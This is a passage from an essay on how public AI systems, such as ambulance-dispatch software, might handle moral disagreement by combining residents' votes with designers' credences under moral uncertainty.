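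Steingrüber and Baum think this argument depends on whether people can go elsewhere. Someone who can easily use another assistant, or buy the meat herself, isn't being coerced. So the case for a vote is weak for one of many competing chatbots and much stronger for the city's ambulance software, because a person having a heart attack can't choose another service.

They also see a problem with defending the vote as a way of finding the truth. Jury theorems assume that a question has a correct answer, but uncertainty about whether moral questions do is part of what motivates the democratic approach. And if the theorems do apply, they could also support using a jury of experts.

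On the opposing view, a public system should do what is most likely right, or what has the least expected wrongness. If it is wrong to let older people die on the grounds that they have fewer years left, a fair vote to do so doesn't make it acceptable. A majority can also neglect those who can't vote, such as children and animals. Steingrüber and Baum add that designers needn't be certain of a moral theory to justify a policy, since they could appeal to a rule for moral uncertainty, such as maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

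But someone has to supply the credences. Residents who disagree with the ambulance designer may see no reason why her 43 per cent should count for more than their votes, and she may have biases she can't detect. Her belief that X is probably wrong gives her a reason to argue against it in public, but it doesn't obviously give her the authority to overrule the city.

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) suggests choosing between the two approaches by *moral risk*, meaning the chance of a moral mistake and how much would be lost. Neither approach is always safer. Guessing people's healthcare preferences from their Amazon purchases may be riskier than consulting moral philosophers, but a careful survey may be less risky than a poor method of weighing the philosophers' evidence.

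### Dividing the work

Averaging the two approaches gives a number that is neither a probability nor a share of the population. X has 60 per cent of the votes and 43 per cent of the designer's credence, so its combined weight would be about 51 per cent and the software would follow X. The designer couldn't use that figure to show a resident that her vote had counted equally or that the policy was probably right.

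Votes and credences are better used for separate purposes. Noothigattu and colleagues would use the vote only when technical and legal solutions have failed, and they hope to add ethical principles that would also take priority over it. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive methods that maximize total welfare within limits on how much harm any person or group may suffer. Steingrüber and Baum suggest, among other possibilities, that the public could identify the relevant reasons and experts could add any that were missing. Votes and credences can also be used at different levels. In one of Robinson's examples, an AI system is unsure how to handle a disagreement about seat belts, treats people's opinions on how to handle it as evidence, and concludes that it should settle the disagreement by a vote.

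In the ambulance case, residents could vote on the order of priority, while the designer proposes a limit on how long anyone in danger can wait. The designer would justify the limit by appealing to moral uncertainty. If Y is correct, leaving someone to die because she is old is a grave wrong, and if X is correct, a modest limit may do relatively little harm. A new argument against X would be a reason to tighten the limit immediately, but the order of priority should stay the same until the next vote.

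The designer may defend one part with reasons that support only the other. She can't call the result democratic if she discounts votes for X because she finds the view implausible. If she cites the 60 per cent as proof that X is right, she needs evidence that residents are good judges of the question and don't tend to make the same mistakes.

The limit also needs a defence, since it overrides some of what people voted for. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what such a limit rules out, who set it and whether it suppresses some groups' views more than others'. If the limit mostly overrides one neighbourhood's preferences, the people there deserve an explanation, even if the designer is right about the risk.
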